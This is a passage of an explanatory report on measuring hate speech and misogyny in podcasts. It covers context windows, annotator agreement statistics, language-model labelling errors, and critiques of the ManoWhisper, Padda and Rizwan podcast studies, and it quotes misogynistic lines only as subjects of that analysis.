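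For hate alone, one model improved slightly with context, from 0.65 to 0.67, and the other three got worse. The largest drop was from 0.55 to 0.37. Because the same context can help one model and hurt another, a project that adds context needs to test its own model with and without it.

### More context is not always better

Menini and colleagues gave their models one, two, three or all of the earlier tweets in a thread, and found no significant difference between these window sizes. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of abuse directed at chatbots, two of the models got worse as the researchers added earlier turns of the conversation.

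People seem to benefit from longer threads. In Menini and colleagues' study, context reduced the number of abusive labels by 42% in the shortest threads and by 56% in the longest. With context, workers judged 12% of tweets abusive when one earlier tweet was available and 6% when there were more than five. That difference overstates the benefit of longer threads, because tweets in long threads were judged abusive less often even without context (14%, compared with 20% in the shortest threads).

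People will also read only so much context. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the preceding discussion, they tended to ignore all of it. The researchers kept only the previous comment and the discussion title, and asked an extra question about the comment to make sure workers read it. A listener given an hour of podcast as context could ignore it too.

Large language models can process far more text at once, but they can also overlook sentences in it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models received either one sentence at a time or a numbered list, mostly 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and had to return the numbers of the harmful sentences. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 6,000 tokens came to about 200 sentences.)

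When Llama and Mistral were given single sentences from a hate speech dataset, they flagged about 90% of the hateful ones. But they flagged about 70% of all the sentences, although only 38% were hateful, which works out to false positive rates of about 60%. When given lists of sentences, the models flagged a more realistic share but missed more of the harmful sentences, especially as the lists got longer. They generally detected harmful sentences more reliably near the beginning of a list, and open hate more reliably than implicit hate.

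Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list may help a model estimate how many sentences are harmful without helping it identify which ones. For a podcast, a long window could therefore make the share of sentences flagged more accurate while leaving many individual flags wrong.

The lists contained random sentences from unrelated posts, so the surrounding text could not explain what any sentence meant. The experiment therefore measured the main drawback of a long window, which is that the model loses track of some sentences, but not the main benefit, which is context. On a real transcript, the benefit might outweigh the drawback, and current large models would probably lose track of fewer sentences than these small ones did.

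A short, well-chosen description can help more than a long window of surrounding text. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), researchers gave large models a two-sentence description of the video each YouTube or TikTok comment was posted on. Recall rose by 12 percentage points on average, and F1 rose by up to 0.10. The descriptions sometimes missed unexpected themes in the comments, and a podcast episode description would have the same weakness when the hosts wander off topic.

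Another option is to add context only where it is likely to matter. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), a follow-up by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, proposes training a model to predict which posts people would judge differently if they saw the previous one. Moderators could then save time by reading the earlier post only in those cases. A podcast project could similarly send sentences with an unexplained "they" to a second, slower check.

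### One monologue, sentence by sentence

Most of these experiments use written threads, where the context is an earlier post, usually by another person. On a podcast, the meaning of a sentence may instead depend on the speaker's own argument, which can run for several minutes.

Padda used software to split podcast transcripts into sentences and a classifier to check each one for misogyny. The dissertation also quotes longer passages, including a 20-second one in which Andrew Tate, a former kickboxer with a large following among young men, argues that fathers should decide whom their daughters marry.

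The table shows one reader's judgements, not the output of Padda's classifier. The reader applied de Gibert and colleagues' three-part test to each of the seven sentences, first alone and then with the two sentences before it. Other readers could disagree about several of these judgements.

| Sentence | Fragment | Alone | With the two sentences before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "don't know what's good for them" | Hateful | Hateful |
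| 2 | "ain't got a fucking clue" | Hateful | Hateful |
| 3 | "who does know what's good for chicks?" | Unclear | Hateful |
| 4 | "Their father." | Not hateful | Hateful |
| 5 | "the men their father says they could marry" | Arguable | Hateful |
| 6 | "this free choice shit" | Unclear | Hateful |
| 7 | "a woman made a good choice?" | Hateful | Hateful |

"Their father" means nothing alone, but after the two preceding sentences it completes the claim that women cannot judge what is good for them and that their fathers should judge instead. Sentence 5 proposes a restriction on women without insulting them, so it is debatable whether it counts as an attack. It would count as misogyny even in isolation under Guest and colleagues' definition, which includes statements that men should control women.

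The same 20 seconds can therefore produce three clear flags, seven flags, or a single flag if someone labels the whole passage. None of these totals is wrong, but they can't be compared directly. If a project labelled one show's sentences in isolation and another's in context, the second show could appear more hateful even if both had broadcast the same monologue.

Sentence labels also locate the hate more precisely than a label for the whole passage. The sentences last about three seconds on average, while the passage lasts 20 seconds, and its label doesn't show which parts are insults and which are steps in the argument. A passage label may be enough for a researcher counting how often Tate makes this argument, but not for an editor who wants to cut one remark.

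A sliding window falls between the two. A program could label every run of three consecutive sentences, moving forward one sentence at a time. Each window would last about nine seconds, similar to the segments in HateClipSeg. An insult surrounded by harmless talk would appear in three windows, so it could produce three flags that together cover five sentences, or about 14 seconds. Adding up the flags would count the insult three times.

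A program can avoid this by using the earlier sentences only as context and labeling only the last one, as in the right-hand column of the table. This keeps the three-second precision, but the program has to process three times as much text as the transcript contains if it attaches two earlier sentences to each one, and 11 times as much if it attaches ten. This method also produces a list of "hateful sentences" that includes "Their father", which would puzzle anyone who read the list without the transcript.

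An annotator could avoid that problem by using the "relation" label from the Stormfront dataset to mark sentences 3 to 6 as hateful in combination and link them to the insults before them. The record would then show where each sentence is and which other sentences it depends on. However, De Gibert and colleagues left sentences with this label out of their classifier tests, so their results don't show whether software can find such groups.

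Even the full 20 seconds leave out the start of Tate's argument. About two and a half minutes before the passage begins, he mocked a female character in a novel, then declared that both fictional and real women are stupid. At three seconds per sentence, that is nearly 50 sentences earlier, far outside a window of two or even ten sentences. The missing context makes little difference here because the first sentence of the passage is openly insulting. It would matter a great deal if a critic had played the same clip and introduced it a minute earlier, because all three methods would flag the critic's episode.

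No published experiment appears to have measured how much preceding audio listeners need to judge a sentence in a podcast. Researchers could adapt the Stormfront method by playing listeners a sentence and letting them go further back in the recording until they were confident of their label. This would show how many sentences need only a short window of context and how often the necessary context comes many minutes earlier.

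## How far human annotators agree

The accuracy figures in the earlier sections compare a classifier's labels with human labels. If two careful people often label the same sentence differently, a classifier that matched one of them perfectly would score badly against the other.

### Kappa and alpha when hate is rare

Suppose two listeners label the same 1,000 sentences of a podcast. Each flags 30 as hateful, but only 15 sentences appear in both sets.

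| | B: hateful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A: harmless | 15 | 955 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

They agree on 970 sentences, or 97%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each flagged 30 sentences at random would agree on about 94%, because both would call most sentences harmless. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

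kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The agreement expected by chance is 0.03 × 0.03 for hateful sentences plus 0.97 × 0.97 for harmless ones, or 0.942. Kappa is therefore about 0.48. Fleiss' kappa extends this correction for chance to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which also gives 0.48 here.

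If listener A were a classifier scored against listener B's labels, A's precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.50. When two annotators flag the same share p of sentences, the F1 of one against the other is kappa + p(1 − kappa), so kappa and F1 are nearly the same when hate is rare. A classifier with an F1 of 0.50 against B would therefore do as well as a second listener.

The disagreement also makes prevalence uncertain. The two listeners agreed in flagging 1.5% of the sentences, and at least one flagged 4.5%. Labelling more sentences can't narrow that range, and neither can the methods for correcting a flagged share, because they assume the listeners' verdicts are correct.

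### What trained annotators and experts achieve

Guest and colleagues trained six annotators with a detailed codebook, and two or three of them labelled each Reddit entry after reading the thread before it. Their kappa for whether an entry was misogynistic was 0.48. If each annotator flagged about a tenth of the entries, one annotator's labels would have an F1 of roughly 0.54 when scored against another's. The team's classifier reached 0.43, so it was closer to human performance than its score alone suggests. The comparison is loose because the team scored the classifier against final labels the annotators settled in weekly meetings, and an annotator might match those better than another annotator's initial labels.

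Agreement was highest for insulting words for women (0.56) and much lower for statements about how women should be treated (0.21). Andrew Tate's claim that fathers should decide whom their daughters marry is one such statement. Annotators would probably agree less on hosts who make statements like this than on hosts who rely on slurs.

Experts in the subject disagree too. For *BiaSWE* (2025), Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues recruited seven people from universities and civil society, including a women's organization and an anti-discrimination agency. Two to four of them labelled each of 450 posts from the Swedish forum Flashback, using guidelines adapted from a project on subtle misogyny in North American film scripts. All the experts who saw a post called it misogynistic in 139 cases (31%), and at least one did in 243 (54%), so the share of posts counted as misogynistic depends on which rule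 a researcher chooses. The experts asked for clearer definitions and more context, since they had seen each post in isolation.

Agreement can be lower still when the task is to judge how extreme a passage is. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022), 13 local fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collected 20,297 passages of extreme speech and labelled them derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. When a second fact-checker labelled passages without seeing the first label, kappa was 0.23. The second fact-checker agreed with 78% of the derogatory labels but only 19% of the dangerous ones, the category that matters most for removal. The task was unusually hard because it included no harmless passages, which are easier to label.

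A BERT model matched some of these labels better than a person did. For India, it recovered 81% of the passages labeled dangerous, while a second annotator recovered about 5%. (Maronikolakis and colleagues call these figures F1 scores, but they appear to be recall, because a program that labels everything derogatory scores 100 for that category.) The model had trained on the original annotators' labels, so it could learn their habits. Since each annotator gathered their own passages, it might also have learned to recognize who had collected a passage. A high score against such labels shows that software can predict them, but not that another expert would accept them.

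### Why annotators disagree

Different causes of disagreement call for different remedies. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes four causes: careless errors, gaps in the instructions, items that contain too little information for any verdict, and the annotator's identity. Researchers can separate some of these by changing one factor at a time.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 tweets but different instructions.

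| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Most of the disagreement on these tweets therefore came from people applying different standards, and giving them a short definition did not align those standards. A one-line definition in a language-model prompt likewise doesn't specify which standard to apply.

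*MuSeD* (De Grazia, Pastells and colleagues, 2025) measured how agreement varied with what annotators could see and hear. Two teams of three people labelled 400 Spanish-language videos from TikTok and BitChute as sexist or not. Kappa for the two teams was about 0.72 for transcripts and on-screen text, 0.74 and 0.82 for audio, and 0.83 and 0.85 for the full videos. Seeing the video changed the final label in 7% of cases. Some of the increase in agreement may have come from practice, because each team labelled the text of its videos before watching them.

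Annotators didn't always agree even when they saw the full video. Among the videos that GPT-4o got wrong, kappa was only 0.61 and 0.70 for those with implicit sexism, such as stereotypes. One showed a man demonstrating the "correct" way for men to sit, and watching it more closely wouldn't tell an annotator whether that is sexist.

Studies disagree on whether annotators' identity affects their labels. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to rate random comments as toxic. But *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) found that gender, age, ethnicity, education and country did not explain how people labelled sexist tweets. Demographic groups can differ on average even when membership poorly predicts an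 individual's labels. Those five traits also don't include political beliefs, which could matter more on a podcast about feminism or immigration. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that attitudes to reclaimed slurs vary within communities, so recruiting annotators from the targeted group wouldn't guarantee agreement.

Carelessness accounts for part of the disagreement, especially among online workers. In the Twitter context experiment, nearly a third of the labels that changed between rounds did so because workers had made a mistake. But carelessness is probably not the main cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, describes a study that sorted disputes over offensive language into sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the most common.

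Some disagreement may remain after a team has fixed everything else. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) cites a study of another language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings. Similarly, two listeners could know a show, hear the whole episode and follow the same rule, yet still disagree about whether the host meant a half-joking remark about women as an attack.

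### When high agreement misleads

A strict rule can make annotators consistent without making their labels suitable for a new purpose. MuSeD's annotators had to label a denunciation or report of sexism as non-sexist. In EXIST, a series of public competitions in detecting sexism, the sexist category includes messages that describe or condemn sexism, such as a woman's account of waking on the subway to find a stranger's hand on her leg (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, *Overview of EXIST 2025*, 2025). Annotators within each project could agree perfectly, and the two projects would still give her account opposite labels. A researcher who used EXIST's yes-or-no labels to find hostile podcasts would also find podcasts that report harassment.

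Selecting similar annotators can also raise agreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga had native speakers label Arabic comments for sexism, and at first accepted anyone who lived in the relevant country. Some participants' labels differed markedly, so the team began to require that participants also be nationals born there. This was reasonable for a study of how each community judges sexism, but we can't tell from a higher kappa whether such screening removes poor work or a legitimate minority view.

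Agreement also depends on the material. HateCheck's annotators agreed almost perfectly because its sentences were meant to be clear. Even when sentences are equally difficult, kappa tends to be higher if hateful and harmless ones are evenly balanced. If two annotators independently catch 90% of hateful sentences and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, their kappa is 0.78 when half the sentences are hateful, 0.51 when 3% are, and 0.27 when 1% are. MuSeD is almost evenly balanced, and HateClipSeg, which has an alpha of 0.817 for whole videos, was collected by searching for hateful terms. The same annotators would probably get lower scores on a random sample of podcast sentences.

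Some projects remove the cases on which annotators disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe an Algerian dataset whose creators kept only comments with unanimous labels. For *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), two annotators reached an average kappa of 0.64, discussed their disagreements, and excluded the unresolved cases from the benchmark. In the worked example, deleting the 30 disputed sentences would raise kappa from 0.48 to 1 without either listener changing a verdict. Testing a classifier on the remaining 970 would measure its performance only on sentences where the listeners agreed.

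Discussion lets annotators resolve disputed cases without deleting them, but it can also change a category greatly. Guest and colleagues' annotators originally applied 188 labels for counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge misogyny, but only ten cases remained after the group discussed them. One person had made 39% of the original labels, and the group decided that many of the entries supported women without answering earlier abuse. The group may well have read the codebook correctly, but the final labels alone give little sign of how uncertain the category's boundary was, so it helps that the team also released the original labels.

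### Enforcing one rule or keeping every judgement

Röttger and colleagues describe two ways to handle disagreement. In prescriptive annotation, a team writes down one view of what counts as hateful, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views and the team keeps all of them.

The best argument for the prescriptive approach is that people can read the rule, dispute it and check whether annotators followed it. Disagreement then reveals annotators' mistakes or gaps in the rule. In Kenya, for example, Maronikolakis and colleagues' fact-checkers disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin were ethnic minorities, because both groups are large and politically powerful but most other groups are pitted against them. The team added a label for large ethnic groups and had the affected passages relabelled. A platform that must apply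 one policy to everyone also needs labels that follow that policy.

No rule covers every sentence, however. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that even experts applying criminal law may reach different verdicts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) says that annotators have difficulty distinguishing hostility to a group from criticism of a policy, and a podcast about immigration would constantly require that distinction. Whoever chooses the rule may also do so without consulting the people the speech targets.

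One argument for descriptive annotation is that keeping every annotator's verdict preserves disagreement that a majority vote discards. If one annotator in three belongs to the group under attack and recognizes an insult that the others miss, the majority label records no insult. But three annotators are too few to represent a population's views on each item, which Röttger and colleagues estimate would take dozens or even hundreds. Without a fixed rule, a careless answer can also look the same as a sincere minority opinion.

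How to score a classifier depends on whether the labels represent a rule or a spread of judgements. Under a rule, the correct label is the one an annotator reaches by applying the rule carefully, and any other output is an error. With a spread of judgements, the target is the share of annotators who chose each label. If two of three listeners call a sentence hateful, the target is 0.67. A classifier that outputs 0.45 misses by 0.22, and one that outputs 0.99 misses by 0.32. Conventional scoring with a threshold of 0.5 would mark the 0.45 wrong and the 0.99 right.

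EXIST lets systems predict either a single label or the spread of annotators' labels, and it scores both kinds of prediction. For its 2025 edition, pairs of students, always one man and one woman, labelled 3,198 TikTok videos, and the organizers kept both labels. Single-label scoring drops items without a majority, which with two annotators presumably means every video they disagreed about. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that in the 2023 edition, which used tweets with six annotators each, the team that ranked highest on single labels came only 14th to 16th on the spread.

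Training a classifier on the spread of annotators' labels has had limited success. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests on 6,731 comments, it brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones, and the models still couldn't reliably identify which comments were disputed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset of hateful, offensive and normal posts. Accuracy was more than 22 percentage points lower on disputed posts than on agreed ones, whether the model learned from majority labels or from the spread, and 28 points lower when it predicted each annotator's label separately.

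Part of the drop in accuracy on disputed posts comes from the scoring. When three annotators split two to one, only two of them match the majority label, so a model that behaved exactly like a typical annotator would also score lower on these posts.

A written rule seems the better basis for comparing podcasts, because two shows' totals mean little if listeners applied different standards to each. The project should still keep every listener's label and calculate any majority from those, because individual labels can't be recovered from a majority.

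### Language models as annotators

A large language model given the same input and settings will usually repeat its label. As with human annotators, this consistency is weak evidence that the labels are valid, and models can be heavily biased in one direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three small open models on tweets. Mistral labelled 60% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech, and Qwen labelled 53%. Zephyr erred in the opposite direction on offensive language, missing 73% of it and flagging only 3% of the harmless tweets.

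Stronger models also tend to over-flag. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to label machine-written text that people had already labelled. GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.87, but it called 748 non-hateful samples hateful and only 270 hateful samples non-hateful. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, GPT-5.6 Terra had an overall score fairly close to those of fine-tuned BERT-type models, but it flagged religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles, whereas the fine-tuned models missed implicit sexism. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition reduced the over-flagging but didn't end it. On a religious podcast, the two types of model could flag very different numbers of sentences despite similar test scores.

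Using several models would help most if they made different mistakes. A majority vote among three models that each mislabelled 5% of sentences would be wrong on only 0.7% if their errors were independent, but on 5% if they all made the same mistakes.

In practice, language models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on general benchmarks and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests, against about 13% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. With only two labels, models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so overlap in hate speech labelling depends on whether they mislabel the same sentences. Four models all mislabelled the same 26 HateCheck sentences, which suggests that they do.

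Mahajan and Rangaswamy also found that four Llama models of different sizes, all fine-tuned on the Indian extreme speech data, made similar errors. Combining them raised the average F1 only from 69.5, the best single model's score, to 70.4. The four models had learned from the same human labels, so all of them could have picked up any peculiarities in those labels.

Agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. A better check is to have several listeners independently label a random sample, then compare the model's labels with each listener's. If the model agrees with the listeners about as well as they agree with one another, it can reasonably serve as one more annotator, provided its disagreements aren't all in the same direction, such as labeling sentences hateful when the listeners don't.

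## Studies that have labelled extremist and political podcasts

Three projects have run classifiers over large numbers of extremist or political podcast episodes and published the results. Only one reports having people check a sample of the flagged passages, and none reports how much its classifier missed.

### ManoWhisper

ManoWhisper belongs to the SIGNAL Network, a group of Canadian university researchers who study misogyny and online extremism. Its collection covers white supremacist shows, QAnon and other conspiracy shows, and shows from the "manosphere", a loose set of online communities built around male grievance. It also includes the "Intellectual Dark Web", a label that Ruest and colleagues apply to commentators such as Joe Rogan and Sam Harris. Flags on these milder shows are more likely to be false than flags on the rest of the collection.

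The software downloads new episodes, transcribes them with Whisper and runs each sentence through two BERT classifiers built by other teams, one for misogyny and one for hate speech. The misogyny classifier has a feature that makes it consider more of the words around each word, but only within the same sentence, because the software classifies each sentence separately.

At the talking speed used in the earlier examples, 100,000 hours of audio would contain very roughly 75 million sentences. Each classifier with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 750,000 of them.

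Ruest and colleagues say the classifiers were validated against human annotations, but they report no precision or recall for podcast sentences. They acknowledge that the classifiers flag some harmless sentences and miss some harmful ones. They advise treating the labels as "indicators rather than definitive judgments", checking every finding by reading the transcript, and not using the scores alone as evidence of harm.

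In one study, the team used more than 11,000 episodes to trace how hosts such as Nick Fuentes and Ben Shapiro responded to a 2024 speech by the American football player Harrison Butker, who urged women to put homemaking before careers. The researchers charted the labels over time and matched spikes to news events. A spike could mean that the hosts became more hostile to women, or it could come from hosts reading out and arguing about a speech on women's roles. Someone has to read the labelled sentences to tell which.

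In another study, the team searched the transcripts for the phrase "this is what a feminist looks like" and identified 19 episodes that used it to disparage feminists. The keyword search did not depend on the classifier, so it could find these episodes even if the classifier had not flagged the phrase. The team then used the misogyny scores to measure how concentrated the hostility was in each episode.

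Other organizations that study extremism also use ManoWhisper. Provincial and federal bodies in Canada, including Public Safety Canada, use it for consultations and research. Ruest and colleagues withhold the details because the work is sensitive, so outsiders can't tell whether these users read the transcripts or relied on the counts. The team concedes that the software doesn't force anyone to read the transcripts. The website also lets users sort episodes by number of flags, which favours long episodes.

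### Misogyny on three extremist shows

Padda, a co-author of the ManoWhisper paper, used the project's transcripts and the same misogyny classifier to study 1,834 episodes by three hosts. The classifier flagged about 4.6% of the sentences in 570 episodes of Andrew Tate's *Tate Speech*, 2.9% in 852 episodes of Fuentes's *America First*, and 4.5% in 412 episodes of Gavin McInnes's *Get Off My Lawn*. Padda reports no error rates for the classifier on podcast speech.

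Padda infers from these low percentages that the shows express misogyny less through slurs than through less openly violent language, such as paternalism and irony. The dissertation's close readings include Tate's line "You have to take care of her and protect and provide", which sounds kind in isolation but is part of a wider argument that men must control women's choices for their own good. They also include Fuentes's promise to "undo a century of feminist propaganda", which doesn't insult anyone.

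The percentages add little support to Padda's argument that most of the misogyny is implicit, because there are other possible reasons why less than 5% of the sentences were flagged. The classifier could be missing open misogyny disguised by a joke, a coded term or a transcription error. The hosts could also spend most of their time on other subjects. Tate's most common topics include his personal brand and combat, and McInnes's include policing and education.

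The first two explanations also overlap. If the classifier does not flag Tate's remark about protecting and providing, it has missed misogyny under a broad definition but is correct under a narrow one.

Listeners could test these explanations by marking a random sample of unflagged sentences, heard in context, as openly misogynistic, implicitly misogynistic or neither. A large implicit group would support Padda's explanation, while a large open group would point to a weak classifier. If nearly all the sentences were neither, the hosts would mostly be talking about something else. Padda instead chose topics for close reading because they were ideologically and emotionally charged, which is a sensible way to study rhetoric but can't show how common it is.

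The flagged shares could also be too high. The next table shows them after the Rogan-Gladen correction, under several assumed error rates. These rates are illustrative, since no published study appears to have measured the actual error rates on these shows.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false positive rate | Tate | Fuentes | McInnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Uncorrected | 4.6% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
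| 70% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 2% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 70% | 3% | 2.4% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 10.4% | 6.1% | 10.1% |

With 70% recall and a 2% false positive rate, about 58% of the flags on Tate's show would be correct, compared with 32% on Fuentes's. At a 3% false positive rate, the formula gives a slightly negative prevalence for Fuentes, which the table sets to zero. With lower recall and a lower false positive rate, about one in 16 of his sentences would be misogynistic. The published 2.9% for Fuentes is compatible with all of these estimates.

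The true figure can't be zero, because Padda quotes open insults to women from the show. But the flagged share does show that the false positive rate on Fuentes's show can't be much above 3%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless sentences, as some did in the benchmark tests, would have flagged roughly 10% or more of his sentences.

If the classifier had the same error rates on all three shows, Fuentes's would contain the smallest share of misogynistic sentences. But Fuentes relies heavily on irony, which could lower recall. With a false positive rate of 0.5% on both his show and Tate's, and recall of 70% for Tate, the two shows would contain the same share of misogynistic sentences if recall for Fuentes were about 41%. The fine-tuned models in Metin and Keküllüoğlu's Turkish test caught far less sarcastic hate than literal hate, so a gap this large is possible, but only if most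 of Fuentes's misogyny is ironic.

A lower share of misogyny wouldn't make his show less hateful overall, either. Some of his most common topics include antisemitic and white supremacist themes, which the misogyny classifier isn't designed to count.

Running the same classifier on ordinary talk shows would make these figures easier to interpret. If it flagged 2% of the sentences on a gardening podcast, most of Fuentes's 2.9% could be false positives. A second classifier, for emotions, put anger at 15.2% in Tate's podcasts and disgust at 17.5% in McInnes's. Padda takes such figures as evidence that grievance saturates the shows, but it's hard to tell whether they are high without scores for other podcasts.

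### A hand check of toxic segments

Rizwan and colleagues studied a broader set of American political podcasts, with 12,322 episodes from 2022 and 2023. They flagged a roughly one-minute segment if Perspective scored any part of it at 0.7 or higher.

Two expert annotators then read the transcripts of 100 randomly chosen flagged segments and confirmed 86, with a kappa of 0.69. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 78% to 91%. Even so, this is better evidence than a benchmark score, because the segments came from the podcasts under study.

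The 86% estimates only precision, because the annotators saw no unflagged segments. Recall would be 81% if the classifier missed 20 toxic segments for every 100 it flagged, and 30% if it missed 200.

The check also has narrower limits. The team ran it only on right-leaning shows and says left-leaning ones followed the same trend, but gives no figures for them. The annotators worked from text, so they couldn't catch transcription errors or hear a joking tone. They had Perspective's definition of toxicity to follow, but the paper describes the 86 confirmed segments as "toxic, vulgar or attacking", which suggests some may have been only vulgar.

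Comparisons with other software gave similar results. Two versions of Detoxify agreed with about 93% of Perspective's flags, and GPT-4o agreed with 86%. These comparisons again covered only the segments that Perspective had flagged, so they can't show what it missed.

### Rude shows and extremist shows

A confirmed flag in this study means that a segment was rude or disrespectful, which does not make it hateful. The most prominent keywords in the flagged segments include "idiot", "stupid", "moron" and several swear words. In one flagged passage that Rizwan and colleagues quote, a speaker on *The New Abnormal* calls former vice president Mike Pence a coward and Dan Quayle the dumbest vice president in the country's history. In another, the radio host Mark Levin calls senior FBI officials frauds and phonies. Neither passage attacks anyone for their race, sex or religion.

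The paper doesn't report how many of the 86 confirmed segments were hateful, so the method's precision at detecting hate is unknown. It is probably far below 86%.

The difference matters for the team's ranking of shows by the percentage of episodes with at least one toxic segment. Some of its results follow.

| Show | Listed as | Episodes | Episodes with a toxic segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Get Off My Lawn* (Gavin McInnes) | Right | 24 | 100% |
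| *Lovett or Leave It* | Left | 119 | 99% |
| *Mea Culpa* | Left | 231 | 97% |
| *Late Night with Seth Meyers* | Left | 255 | 29% |
| *The Ben Shapiro Show* | Right | 229 | 27% |
| *Bannon's War Room* | Right | 1,184 | 15% |

*Lovett or Leave It*, a comedy panel show, scores within a point of the podcast hosted by the founder of the Proud Boys. *Bannon's War Room* ranks below a late-night comedy programme, even though Rizwan and colleagues single out Steve Bannon's podcast when they discuss the coordination of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The list may be a fair guide to which podcasts contain insults and swearing, but it is a poor guide to which are extremist, because comedy shows rank so high.

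McInnes's show appears in both this study and Padda's. Every episode counted as toxic in one, while only 4.5% of sentences were labelled misogynistic in the other. These results are compatible because a single toxic segment is enough for a whole episode to count as toxic, and an hour-long episode has about 800 sentences, of which 4.5% would be about 36.

### Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning shows

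Rizwan and colleagues study each flagged segment, or anchor, together with the ten segments before it and the ten after it. They call this sequence a toxic conversation chain. They analysed 8,634 chains from 9,166 right-leaning episodes (0.9 per episode) and 7,124 chains from 3,156 left-leaning episodes (2.3 per episode).

Episode length doesn't explain the gap, since episodes average about 53 minutes on both sides. The rates are about 1.1 and 2.5 chains per hour of audio.

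Swearing could explain much of the difference between left- and right-leaning shows. Swear words are prominent among the keywords in flagged segments, and several of the right-leaning shows, including Sean Hannity's and Mark Levin's, also air on American radio, where broadcasting rules restrict swearing. But the published keyword analysis covers only right-leaning shows, with a remark that the left-leaning results were very similar, so it doesn't establish which side swears more. The team could have tested this explanation by removing the swear words and rescoring the segments. Perspective's separate score for attacks on identity would have been closer to a measure of hate.

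A few shows account for many of the chains. *Mea Culpa* and *Lovett or Leave It* supplied about 45% of the left-leaning chains from 11% of the episodes, and five right-leaning shows supplied 64% of the right-leaning chains from 15% of the episodes. Chains can also overlap, so a five-minute rant could contain five flagged segments and count as five chains. The totals therefore partly reflect how long rants last.

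The sorting of shows into left and right is also doubtful. *The New Abnormal* is on the right-leaning list, where it is one of the five largest sources of toxic chains, but the speaker in the printed passage is attacking Republicans for their "authoritarian shift to the right". *Conversations With Coleman* and *The MeidasTouch Podcast* (under two spellings) appear on both lists, so the 52 podcasts seem to be 50 distinct shows.

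Moving *The New Abnormal* to the left-leaning list would correct the most obvious of these errors and widen the gap between the two sides. The share of episodes with at least one toxic segment would fall from the published 33% to 32% for right-leaning shows and rise from 47% to 50% for left-leaning shows. The sorting errors therefore don't create the gap, but they do undermine claims about which shows account for most of the toxicity on the right.

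Even if every label and political category were correct, the comparison would describe only these shows. Rizwan and colleagues urge caution about the prevalence of toxicity because their collection is a small subset of political podcasts.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will close on December 31. Jigsaw planned to stop handling requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026, and it is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues document how dependent several research fields became on this one company's service.

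After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the scoring of the 12,322 episodes or score new ones on the same scale. Detoxify is an obvious substitute because it agreed with 93% of Perspective's flags, but that figure doesn't show how many segments it would flag that Perspective didn't. If there were many, podcasts would appear to become more toxic in the month that a project switched tools.

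Researchers who want to continue an existing series should therefore run both tools on the same random sample of segments before the deadline. They could then estimate how much of any later change came from switching tools.

ManoWhisper is less exposed to this problem because its classifiers are replaceable and its team can rescore existing transcripts. If a better classifier becomes available, the team can run it on the whole archive and compare the old and new labels on the same episodes. This keeps the scores consistent over time, although it doesn't show that either classifier is accurate.

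### Studying Rumble podcasts without hate labels

*Podcast Outcasts* (Balci, Patel and colleagues, 2025) studied political podcasts without deciding which sentences were hateful. It compared 6,272 videos from the 100 most-viewed podcast channels on Rumble with the same number from popular YouTube podcasters. Rumble is a video site that hosts several right-wing figures whom YouTube has banned or restricted.

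The team transcribed the videos, split the transcripts into sentences and used software to group sentences with similar meanings into topics, such as vaccines or abortion. About 2% of the videos had transcripts without punctuation, so a separate program predicted where their sentences ended. The team then compared the 20 most common topics on each site with the 20 most common in samples of left-wing, centrist and right-wing political videos.

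| Source of the 20 topics | Shared with the left | Shared with the centre | Shared with the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumble | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| YouTube | 4 | 6 | 5 |

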